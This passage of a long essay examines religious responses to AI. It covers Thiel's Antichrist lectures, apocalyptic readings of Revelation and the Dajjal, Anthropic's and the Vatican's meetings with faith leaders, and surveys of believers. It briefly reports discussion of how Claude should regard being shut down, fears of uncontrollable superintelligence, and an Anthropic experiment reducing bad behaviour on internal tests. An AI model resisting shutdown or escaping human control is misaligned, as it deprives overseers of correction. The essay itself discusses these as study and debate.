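Christian media carry similar warnings. CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026) features Ben Peterson, a combat veteran and author who warned against depending too much on AI after a run of technical failures in November. The Christian Post's *YouTuber who claims to have predicted Trump's assassination attempt* (2026) reports on Brandon Biggs, who warns of an "AI metamorphosis" into what he calls Super Intelligence. One sermon and two news stories show that the subject has reached churches and Christian media, but surveys are a much better guide to how many Christians agree.

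### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The best-known person now talking about the Antichrist draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is a Protestant and a major investor in technology. He set out his view in an interview for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, and then in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. His argument goes roughly like this:

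1. The Antichrist will rule the whole world, but novelists who imagined his rise never explained how he would get so much power. In their books he gives hypnotic speeches and people submit.
2. Since 1945 people have known that their weapons could end civilisation, and they have added AI and engineered diseases to the list of dangers.
3. People who are frightened enough will accept a world government that promises to keep them safe.
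4. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, that government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere.
5. So if the Antichrist comes to power, he will do it by talking about Armageddon all the time.

Thiel thinks Christians should fear the people who promise to protect them from AI, whereas the usual reading is that they should fear AI itself because the Antichrist will use it. According to Gizmodo, he said in his opening lecture that in the twenty-first century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of this type. Some Christians have mistaken his argument for a warning against AI. For example, TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, reported that Thiel expects the beast itself to be deeply connected to AI.

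The Nerd Reich's openly hostile *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’* quotes transcripts of all four lectures. In the lectures, Thiel argues that the Antichrist will be young, because he has only one lifetime to conquer the world and because Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33. He also says such a ruler could use tax treaties and financial surveillance, and admits that his own companies have been "partially co-opted". Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities in several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with ordinary Christian belief.

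Thiel has since published two essays with Sam Wolfe in *First Things*. *Voyages to the End of the World* follows the Antichrist through four works of fiction, from Bacon's *New Atlantis* to the Japanese comic *One Piece*. It argues that the secular question "One world or none?" has only one sensible answer, while a Christian asked "Antichrist or Armageddon?" can reply "neither" and look for a third way. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which followed Thiel's lectures in Rome in March 2026, argues that Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times and saw the liberal theologian Hans Küng as resembling the Antichrist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents this second essay as an attack on people who regulate technology, but the essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

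Thiel is right that a government able to read every keystroke would be terrifying, and people who want strict global controls on AI should say how they would prevent one. But controls don't have to go that far. Most countries have agreed to ban chemical weapons, and they let inspectors into their factories without giving up their independence.

His use of scripture is weaker. He calls "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist, citing Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In that verse, Paul says destruction will come suddenly while people are talking of peace and safety, and he doesn't mention an Antichrist. His warning against complacency fits people who say AI is harmless at least as well as people who say it might kill us.

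Thiel also argues that we should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody worries about the Antichrist. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow (2026) says it is untrue that nobody discusses the Antichrist, and Hutchinson's congregation is presumably a counterexample too. Neglect alone also doesn't show that a danger deserves more worry, since people neglect some dangers because they are unlikely.

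Lichtenberg's main complaint is that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel. That resemblance is a good reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Lichtenberg's better point is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, even unwittingly, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation would work.

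Christians can take the Antichrist seriously and still reject Thiel's remedy. Paul mentions a *katechon*, or restrainer, that holds back the "man of lawlessness". Thiel thinks anti-communism played this role in the Cold War, and that the United States could be either the restrainer or the Antichrist. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to modern debates about the katechon decades ago, replied in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025). Palaver fears a new alliance between church and state, and argues that sincere Christian faith restrains evil well enough without an empire.

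### Is Revelation about Rome?

The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) describes a podcast in which the theologian Michael Bird asked N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm. Wright called the Antichrist "a very American question" and linked it to dispensational speculation, which he said Britain has almost none of. Thiel had lectured on the Antichrist in Oxford, and British Christians had shown much less interest in the subject than Americans.

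Wright seems to be right about Britain today. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* (September 2026), two of the British Christian scientists and ministers asked about superintelligence compared it to the Tower of Babel rather than to the Antichrist. But Darby developed his scheme in Britain and Ireland, and according to Seen & Unseen, Britain's rulers cast Napoleon as the Antichrist. An idea's popularity in one particular country also doesn't show that it is false.

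The stronger objection, which Wright makes in his own commentary on Revelation, is that John was writing about the Roman Empire. John addresses seven churches in what is now western Turkey and tells them that these things "must soon take place". He later explains that the beast's seven heads are seven hills, and Rome was famous for its seven hills. Hebrew letters also serve as numbers, and the letters of "Neron Kaisar", the emperor Nero, add up to the number of the beast:

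50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200 = 666

Some early manuscripts of Revelation give the number as 616 instead of 666. The Latin form of Nero's name drops the final "n" of "Neron", which lowers the total by 50 to 616. This match makes a connection to Nero very likely.

The speaking image also makes sense without computers. Cities in the region had statues of the emperor, and in about 112 the governor Pliny reported that he made suspected Christians offer incense and wine to the emperor's statue, and executed those who refused to give up their faith. The satirist Lucian describes a second-century prophet who made a puppet snake talk through a hidden tube. The chapter of Revelation after the one about the beast's mark describes 144,000 people with the names of Christ and God on their foreheads. Hardly anyone expects those names to be microchips, so it is inconsistent to insist that the beast's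 mark must be one.

Dispensationalists can reply that Nero did not rule every nation, that Christ has not returned, and that a prophecy can have more than one fulfilment. Thiel and Wolfe note that medieval theologians treated Nero as a forerunner of an Antichrist still to come. So the Roman reading doesn't rule out a future beast, but it removes the reason for looking to technology to explain the chapter, since John's first readers could have understood it in Roman terms.

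Other Christians read the beast as a symbol of any power that demands the loyalty people owe to God. On this view, a dictator who used AI to make people worship him would be a beast, as Nero was. Believers should refuse to cooperate with him, but they couldn't use his rise to work out when the End Times will come.

### The Dajjal

The Qur'an does not mention the Dajjal, but many hadiths do. In the best-known reports, he is blind in one eye, and every believer can read the word "unbeliever" written between his eyes. He travels like rain driven by the wind, commands the sky to rain, and kills a man and revives him. He brings something like paradise and something like hell, but each is the other. He stays for forty days, one as long as a year, one as long as a month and one as long as a week. Jesus then returns and kills him at Ludd, now the Israeli city of Lod.

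Muslims connected the Dajjal with machines long before AI. The Ahmadiyya movement, which most other Muslims regard as outside Islam, interpreted the donkey he rides in some reports as the railway. In *The Road to Mecca* (1954), Muhammad Asad, an Austrian convert from Judaism, suggested that the Dajjal stands for modern technical civilisation, which is one-eyed because it sees only material progress.

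Preachers in online videos now match features of the Dajjal, the false messiah of Islamic tradition, to AI. They interpret his single eye as a camera or screen, his speed as that of a network, and his false paradise as virtual reality. In a hadith whose authenticity scholars dispute, he offers to raise a Bedouin's parents from the dead, and two devils appear in their place. Commercial chatbots that imitate the dead understandably remind people of this story. These claims circulate mostly in short clips, so it is hard to know how many Muslims believe them.

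Many details in the hadiths count against treating AI as the Dajjal himself. They describe a curly-haired man who resembles a particular person Muhammad's companions knew. In one famous report, a traveller named Tamim al-Dari finds him already alive and chained on an island. The twelfth-century jurist Qadi Iyad concluded from the reports that the Dajjal is a specific individual, and most Sunni scholars have agreed. The Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh (d. 1905) instead interpreted him as a symbol of superstition and fraud. Abduh's reading could apply to deceptive uses of AI, but it would apply equally to any other fraud, so it gives no reason to single out AI or to think the end is near.

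The hadiths also contain a warning against hastily identifying someone as the Dajjal. Some of Muhammad's companions suspected that Ibn Sayyad, a strange boy in Medina, was the Dajjal, and one of them, Umar, asked permission to kill him. Muhammad refused, saying that if the boy was the Dajjal, Umar would not be able to overcome him, and if he wasn't, killing him would do no good. Muslim scholars often add that, according to the Qur'an, only God knows when the Hour will come.

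### Would God let AI kill everyone?

In *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), the pastor Joseph Mattera argues that only God has the authority to end the human race. He cites God stopping the builders of Babel, and Jesus saying that God would cut short the days of disaster because otherwise nobody would survive. Mattera believes history will end with Christ's return and a renewed creation, not with machines ruling over ruins. Wright likewise says that God limits the damage sinful people can do.

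If the New Testament is right that some believers will be alive when Christ returns, Mattera's conclusion follows, because humanity can't die out first. But it offers much less comfort than it seems to. In Revelation, one set of disasters has power to kill a quarter of the earth, and a later one kills a third of mankind. If both numbers are literal and apply in turn, half of humanity would die, which today would be about four billion people. Mattera accepts that people could cause enormous devastation. A government with no interest in theology would try to prevent a disaster on that scale just as urgently as extinction.

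If God has promised to stop superintelligence, he might do it through people who refuse to build it. Wright wants Christians to pray for wise leaders and take responsibility for the world, and he recalls that people in the 1950s feared a nuclear annihilation that governments managed to avoid. Some Christians want to stop superintelligence without appealing to prophecy. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* quotes a statement by "people of faith" who support powerful AI tools but oppose smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control.

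Someone who thinks AI belongs to the beast faces a different problem. If God has already fixed the beast's forty-two months, no campaign or treaty can prevent them. In Revelation, believers are called to endure and to refuse the mark, even if they die for it. A Christian who reads it this way might bravely resist AI but campaign only half-heartedly for AI safety. Thiel avoids this fatalism by treating the future as open. He told the Hoover Institution that God will work everything out in the end, but that human choices still matter.

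Muslims believe that God will one day end all life on earth, but most expect the Dajjal and Jesus to come first, so they too can doubt that AI will kill everyone tomorrow. Their tradition is clear about what to do in the meantime. In one hadith, Muhammad says that if the Hour arrives while you are holding a palm seedling, you should plant it if you can.

### What could count against these readings?

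The people Christians have identified as the Antichrist include Attila the Hun, Muhammad, the emperor Frederick II, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt, according to lists compiled by Thiel and Wolfe and by The Lamp. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* calls AI "the monster of the moment", after nuclear weapons and pandemic research. If interpreters find a match for nearly every powerful ruler and invention, finding one for AI is weak evidence that the End Times are near.

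Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the end will come within a generation. Suppose also that the chance of preachers matching the newest technology to Revelation is 95 percent if the end is coming and 90 percent if it isn't. Learning that preachers have made such a match should then raise that person's estimate only to about 1.05 percent.

A specific prediction would be a much better test. Dispensationalists expect a ruler to sign a seven-year treaty with Israel, break it after three and a half years, and enter a rebuilt temple in Jerusalem to declare himself God. If all of that happened on schedule, sceptics would have to reconsider. If a ruler whom preachers had named as the Antichrist died without doing these things, the preachers should admit that they were wrong about him. The claim that AI "could provide tools" for some future tyrant can't be tested this way, because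 no event could show it to be false.

Thiel's reading is somewhat easier to check. He fears that limits on AI will lead to a world state. If governments agreed to such limits and their countries stayed independent and free for the next fifty years, that would count against his view. If a company or an army used unregulated AI to take over the world, he would have been wrong about who posed the threat.

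## What happens when religious leaders, AI developers and campaigners meet?

While some preachers warn their congregations about AI, other religious leaders have met the people who build it. The best-known meetings took place in 2026. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, held several of them to get advice on how Claude should behave. Campaigners against superintelligence wanted the churches to lend moral authority to their cause. The religious leaders hoped to influence the technology while companies were still deciding what to build.

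### The older debates about enhancement

Theologians had argued with transhumanists for years before this, mostly about human enhancement and mostly at conferences and in journals. One of the fullest exchanges appeared in *The Global Spiral*, Metanexus's online magazine. In 2008 Hava Tirosh-Samuelson edited an issue in which Ted Peters and other scholars criticised transhumanism. In 2009 the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More edited a reply, whose contributors included Max More.

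Those debates had little practical effect. Nobody knew how to upload a mind, for example, so a theologian who won that argument would have had nothing to stop. But both sides published their arguments, so readers can still judge them. AI companies' conversations with clergy are more important because a company can change how its chatbot treats millions of people, but most of those conversations are private.

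### Anthropic's guests

In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Christians, including clergy, academics and business people, to its San Francisco headquarters for two days. According to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026), they discussed how Claude should respond to grieving users, how it should regard being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God". One participant said that some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a creature to which they owed moral duties, while others found that idea unhelpful.

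Anthropic trains Claude partly on a 29,000-word "constitution" that describes the character the company wants it to have. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, explains the company's reasoning in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Anthropic can't write a rule for every situation, so it wants to give Claude a general disposition to behave well. Religious communities have tried to do this with people for thousands of years.

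Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who directs the organisation AI and Faith, describes the difficulty of reconciling religious advice in its *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Anthropic's staff told the group about earlier advice on how Claude should respond to users in despair. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind them that they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment, and that we have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, but Cootsona wondered how anyone could integrate them.

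Beliefs about the soul can't be averaged, because there is no halfway point between having a soul and not having one. Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, which has the same problem. Claude could give Catholic answers to Catholics and Buddhist answers to Buddhists, but many people in despair won't mention a religion. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Paolo Carozza, who warns that AI tends to mix traditions together until it "makes sense of none of it". The anthropologist Webb Keane adds that people who treat religion as a rule book favour Judaism, Christianity and Islam over faiths that are not mainly systems of ethics.

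In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to learn how good character forms, not to align Claude with any one tradition. This is more promising than averaging doctrines, since a Catholic and a Buddhist can disagree about the soul and still agree that people learn patience by practising it. But it works only as far as the traditions agree about what good character is.

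By May 2026 Anthropic had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It later consulted a Hindu monk (Ramesh, 2026, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*). One visitor, writing for Religion News Service (2026), was struck by an AI's response about the value of unhurried presence and compared it to what Sufis call the "polishing of the heart". Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, including religious writing, so it is unsurprising that visitors recognize their own traditions in the models' responses.

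The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group, organised the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York in spring 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organisations among the participants. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helped to lead the project, wants the faiths to agree on principles that companies will follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities.

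### An atheist at the Vatican

The Vatican had dealt with technology companies for years. In 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed. Popes had always left the presentation of encyclicals to others, and Vatican officials don't usually invite outsiders to take part. But on 25 May 2026 Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in person, and the speakers included Chris Olah, an atheist who co-founded Anthropic, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026).

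Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, chaired the event. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026) summarises the speeches. Cardinal Fernández and Anna Rowlands spoke about human limits and Catholic social teaching. The theologian Léocadie Lushombo drew attention to vulnerable workers and communities, and thought AI could help people in poorer countries be heard. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's development office, called the future of AI "a building site" and said its direction depends on human choices.

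In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), Olah began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, among them money, competition between countries, and pride. He therefore asked for critics whom those incentives cannot influence. He also asked for the Church's help with three questions: how to share the gains from AI with poor countries, what a good human life would look like alongside AI, and what AI models are.

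Leo accepted the offer of dialogue. He said the Church has no technical answers but has "a wisdom concerning the human". He then warned against weapons that nobody can control and against algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or work.

### What "disarming" AI means

At the presentation, Leo said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from ways of thinking that make it a tool of domination, exclusion and death. This applies to weapons but also to much else. He also rejects the assumption that technical power gives people a right to govern.

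The encyclical's appeal to developers rests partly on subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that higher authorities should not take over what people and local communities can do for themselves (English text from CBCEW, the bishops' conference of England and Wales). Catholics have usually applied this to the state, but Leo thinks large technology companies are the highest authority in digital life. He wants independent checks on these companies, openness about their algorithms, fair access to data, and ways for people to challenge decisions.

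The other principle is that God gave the earth's goods to everybody, so the right to private property has limits. Leo includes patents, algorithms and data among those goods. Asking for them to be shared is much more radical than asking companies to behave well, and it conflicts with some safety measures, such as restricting access to a model that could help someone make a weapon. Leo asks for "adequate" sharing, which leaves room to hold back the most dangerous systems, but somebody would have to decide which those are.

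### The Vatican's commission and the October meeting

On 3 May, Leo also approved a commission to coordinate the Vatican's own work on AI, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026). The commission first met on 17 June, and its members come from four Vatican departments and three papal academies. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) describes the commission's likely first tasks as listing existing projects and working on guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI. The commission has no power over companies, but it is meant to advise Catholics elsewhere and talk with businesses and scientists.

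On 30 October members of the commission met AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence. The institute's chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, had asked the Church two years earlier to call for a pause in developing superintelligence, according to McLellan. At the October meeting, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said AI developers themselves admit there is a good chance their plans will kill everyone. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes him as saying, "We must turn aside from this trajectory before it is too late".

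Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, offered the scientists five considerations:

1. The future of AI depends on human choices, and people must sometimes refuse to use it.
2. Machines are tools, not persons.
3. Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control.
4. AI should serve the common good, especially the good of people most in need.
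5. The principles are mostly known already, so the most urgent need is for institutions that can apply them.

None of these is a call for a pause, which Tegmark had wanted. But Leo explained the first by saying that a reliable system is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose effects nobody can properly foresee or control. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to oppose building superintelligence now. He was more definite about weapons, urging governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous ones.

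Under the last point he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI harms. When Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist, he is expressing a fear of international bodies of this kind. Leo partly anticipates this worry in his encyclical, where he writes that such institutions must respect the diversity of peoples and nations.

### Should an AI have legal rights?

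Leo gave two reasons against granting AI systems rights or legal personhood. The first is that they have no experiences, bodies, joy or pain. Olah had been less certain in May, when he told the Vatican audience that his team finds states inside AI models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he does not know what this means. A state can function like fear, for example by making a system avoid something, without anyone feeling afraid. So his team's findings don't refute Leo, but they make certainty harder to defend.

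Leo's other reason is that legal personhood would hide the humans responsible and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". This is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on what AI systems feel. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but a robot with no money can't compensate anybody. More than 150 experts objected, partly because manufacturers could then escape liability.

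Defenders of AI personhood can point out that companies are legal persons, yet courts can sometimes punish their directors. Lawmakers could similarly give an AI limited legal status and keep its maker liable. Leo's argument also doesn't apply to every kind of protection. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals without making them legal persons, and if AI systems turned out to suffer, a similar law could protect them without shielding any company from liability.

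### Signatures on letters

Campaigners have also asked religious leaders to sign public statements. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors with ties to Donald Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter about AI. They wanted the United States to win the AI race, but not by building machines beyond human control. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which focused on removing obstacles to development. If the letter influenced the plan, it did so only by supporting the goal of winning the race, which Trump already shared.

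In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Moore signed, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Other signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

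As a friar, Benanti adds little by signing to the evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous, and far less than Hinton does. But the statement also makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence, and religious leaders know a good deal about what many ordinary people would accept. However, Benanti did not commit the Vatican by signing, and Moore cannot speak for all evangelicals.

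### What has changed so far?

Most of the results are still plans.

| Encounter | Documented result | Stated intention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's consultations | Three Catholics named among contributors to Claude's constitution; one experiment | Further changes to Claude's values and tests |
| New York roundtable | A first meeting | Principles that companies will follow |
| Vatican commission | Seven Vatican bodies now coordinate their work | Guidelines on the Holy See's own use of AI |
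| October meeting | The commission heard from outside scientists | International institutions and a ban on autonomous weapons |
| Letters on superintelligence | Religious names on public appeals | A ban until safety and public support are established |

One of the three Catholics is Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture office, which co-wrote *Antiqua et Nova*. Anthropic's acknowledgement shows that he contributed to the constitution, but not which parts he influenced.

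The most concrete result of these meetings is an experiment at Anthropic. At one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can serve as someone's outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an important action, and the company reports "markedly lower" rates of bad behaviour on several internal tests. It does not yet know whether the reminder itself helped or whether Claude only needed to pause. Comparing the tool with one that returned an empty message would help to isolate the reminder's effect. The scholars in that session may not have been religious, and the company describes an experiment, not a change to the Claude that customers use.

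### Do companies want moral cover?

Critics suspect that companies consult clergy mainly to look good. The timing of the March meeting gave them some grounds, because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Green told the *Post* that some of the Christians wondered at first whether the company was looking for political allies. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, sees "some aspect of PR" in such meetings, along with sincere questioning by some staff.

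The four participants who spoke to the *Post* all thought Anthropic was sincere. Green argues that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were not, and that the backlash would be hard to survive. He may be right, but Anthropic chose the guests, and they had only two days with grateful hosts in which to judge its motives.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, would judge companies by what they do and what their business rewards, rather than by their sincerity. Olah's speech supports her view, since he said incentives will influence the labs however good their intentions. Even a sincere company can gain moral cover. Companies could best answer the suspicion by publishing the advice they receive, what they did with it and what they rejected. Shields's view that regulation "can't keep up" makes publishing this more important, because voluntary principles could become an excuse for having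 no laws.

Dylan Baker, the engineer who doubts that AI deserves to be feared, makes a different complaint, that these conversations assume companies will build the technology. Olah did say that Anthropic and the leaders it has met share the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", which doesn't address whether it should come. Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley, replies that the technology is developing anyway, and that refusing to help people who ask for partnership would be "morally reprehensible". His reply is reasonable as long as the partners remain free to tell a company to stop. Leo has kept that freedom, sharing a platform with Olah in May and then, in October, welcoming scientists who want the AI industry to change course.

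Campaigners deserve the same suspicion. The Future of Life Institute employs Boyd to build support among believers, and it gains respectability from a meeting with the pope, just as Anthropic does. The Church should expect both to quote it selectively, though that is no reason to think either is wrong about AI.

### Do religious leaders know enough about AI?

Religious leaders often admit that they lack technical knowledge. Leo did so at the launch, and Cootsona asks whether he and his colleagues have enough "ethical and technical acumen" to make good decisions even if Anthropic followed all their advice. Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI under Joe Biden, doubts that religion is the best place to look for answers about AI ethics. She thinks companies turned to it after discovering that there were no simple universal principles to adopt.

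Olah argues in defence that many of the questions aren't technical. Engineers know how to change a chatbot's character, but that doesn't tell them which character to choose. A priest who has sat with hundreds of bereaved families may well know more than an engineer about what a grieving person needs to hear. But he is much less likely to know whether a model will behave in public as it does in tests, and if it doesn't, a plan to make it kind would fail.

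People who don't understand a subject also depend on whoever explains it to them. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, told Fauria that the company first described its models in layman's terms and then asked for reactions. She found the discussion rigorous. But guests who learn about a product from its maker can't easily notice what the maker has left out. Olah's request for independent critics will therefore be hard to meet unless religious leaders have their own technical advisers. The Vatican's October meeting gave them some, but Russell and Tegmark have a cause to promote too, so the commission should also hear from scientists who disagree with them.

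## Are religious people more wary of advanced AI?

The many statements about AI by popes, pastors and scholars are a poor guide to what ordinary believers think. Surveys and experiments are a better guide, and their results are mixed. Religious people seem to like automation somewhat less than secular people do, but religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice more often than secular Americans do. Most of the research comes from the United States and concerns robots, chatbots or AI in daily life, not superintelligence.

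### What transhumanists believe

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005, and more than 1,100 replied. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that 62 percent described their outlook as secular, including 30 percent who were atheists and 16 percent who were agnostics, while 24 percent called themselves religious or spiritual. Protestants made up 4 percent of the total, Catholics and Buddhists 2 percent each, and Muslims 1 percent, or about a dozen people. *The Compatibility of Religion and Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2012) reports similar results for a 2007 survey, in which almost a third of respondents were religious or spiritual.

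Transhumanists are unusually secular in a world where about three-quarters of people identify with a religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, where nearly three-quarters of members were theists, is an exception.

The religious minority also didn't seem to expect progress to come from God. When asked whether it would come from "human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace, or redemption", 93 percent of members said yes. Since 24 percent of members were religious and only 7 percent didn't say yes, at least 17 of every 24 religious members must have said yes, if the same people answered both questions. But the question is hard to answer for anyone who thinks, as many Christian transhumanists do, that God works through human accomplishment.

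About 78 percent of members would consider mind uploading "if it was the only way you could continue as a conscious person". Hughes compares this with a pilot survey by the sociologist William Bainbridge, whose 430 respondents included about 100 transhumanists. A third of the atheists and agnostics in that survey supported uploading, while 10 to 20 percent of firm believers in God did. Including transhumanists probably widened this gap, since most are secular and most like the idea of uploading.

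### What the polls ask

Religious and secular Americans disagreed sharply about human enhancement in a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of more than 4,700 adults. Pew asked about editing babies' genes to prevent disease, implanting chips in the brain to improve concentration, and using synthetic blood to increase strength and stamina. Roughly six in ten of the most religious thought each one would meddle with nature and cross a line. Most of the least religious saw them as no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves. The most religious objected to the gene editing about as much as to the other two, although its purpose was medical. Catholic theologians, who distinguish healing from enhancing, would have expected a bigger difference.

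Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the 2021 figures as 37 and 18 percent. Nearly all the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

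These totals cover Americans in general, so they don't show whether believers feel differently. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers by Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist polling organisation. Of these, 61 percent said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Concern was higher among those with evangelical beliefs (67 percent) than among the rest (55 percent). Respondents split almost evenly on whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons, with 44 percent in favour and 43 percent against.

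The gap between Lifeway's 61 percent and Pew's 52 percent doesn't show that churchgoers are more worried about AI, because someone could welcome AI at work and still dislike the idea of it writing sermons. Lifeway also surveyed only churchgoers, so its results can show a difference between two kinds of Protestant but not between believers and everyone else.

In a supplementary study for *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) found that religious people were less favourable to automation than nonreligious people, both around the world and within the United States. The difference remained when they compared people with similar attitudes to science, so a general dislike of science doesn't explain it.

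Some evidence points the other way. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers students in Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that more religious people express more trust in AI. But it also reports that people whose religiosity is stable trust AI less than people whose religiosity does not change. Those descriptions mean the same thing, so the finding needs confirming elsewhere.

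### How age could create a gap

Even if religious people are more wary of advanced AI than secular people, religion may not be the cause. In many Western countries religious people are older on average, and older people may be more wary of new technology for reasons unrelated to religion.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a pollster interviews 1,000 religious and 1,000 secular people. Religious or not, 40 percent of people under 50 and 60 percent of older people are wary of AI.

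| | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 300 people, 120 wary (40%) | 700 people, 280 wary (40%) |
| 50 and over | 700 people, 420 wary (60%) | 300 people, 180 wary (60%) |
| Everyone | 540 wary (54%) | 460 wary (46%) |

Religious people are eight percentage points more likely to be wary of advanced AI, but only because more of them are older. Within each age group, religious and nonreligious people are equally likely to be wary.

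The size of this effect can change over time. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, young Americans have become more concerned about AI and less excited about it. If people under 50 in the example became as wary as their elders, both groups would be at 60 percent and the gap would disappear, even though nobody's religion had changed.

Education can mislead in the same way if people with less schooling are both more religious and more anxious about losing their jobs. Politics may also mislead, because religious Americans tend to be conservative. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper, found that conservatives were more averse to AI in uses such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis, though it did not cover human-level AI. Politics is harder to adjust for than age because religion may well make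 some people more conservative, whereas it can't change their age. If it does, comparing only people with the same politics could remove part of religion's effect along with the distortion.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Americans are more religious than most Western Europeans, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. Someone who pooled these answers might attribute to religion a difference that came from American news, laws or employers.

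### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence against the idea that believers avoid AI. The researchers surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, balancing each sample by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. The main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", answered from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They measured religious behaviour by averaging how often people prayed and attended services, on the same scale.

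People who were more religious asked chatbots for advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, so religious behaviour accounted for about a tenth of the variation in advice-seeking. The link held after controls for age, education, income, social status and politics. With those controls, each extra point of religious behaviour was associated with about 0.3 of a point more advice-seeking. Someone who prayed and attended services daily would score about 1.8 points higher on the seven-point advice-seeking scale than someone who never did either.

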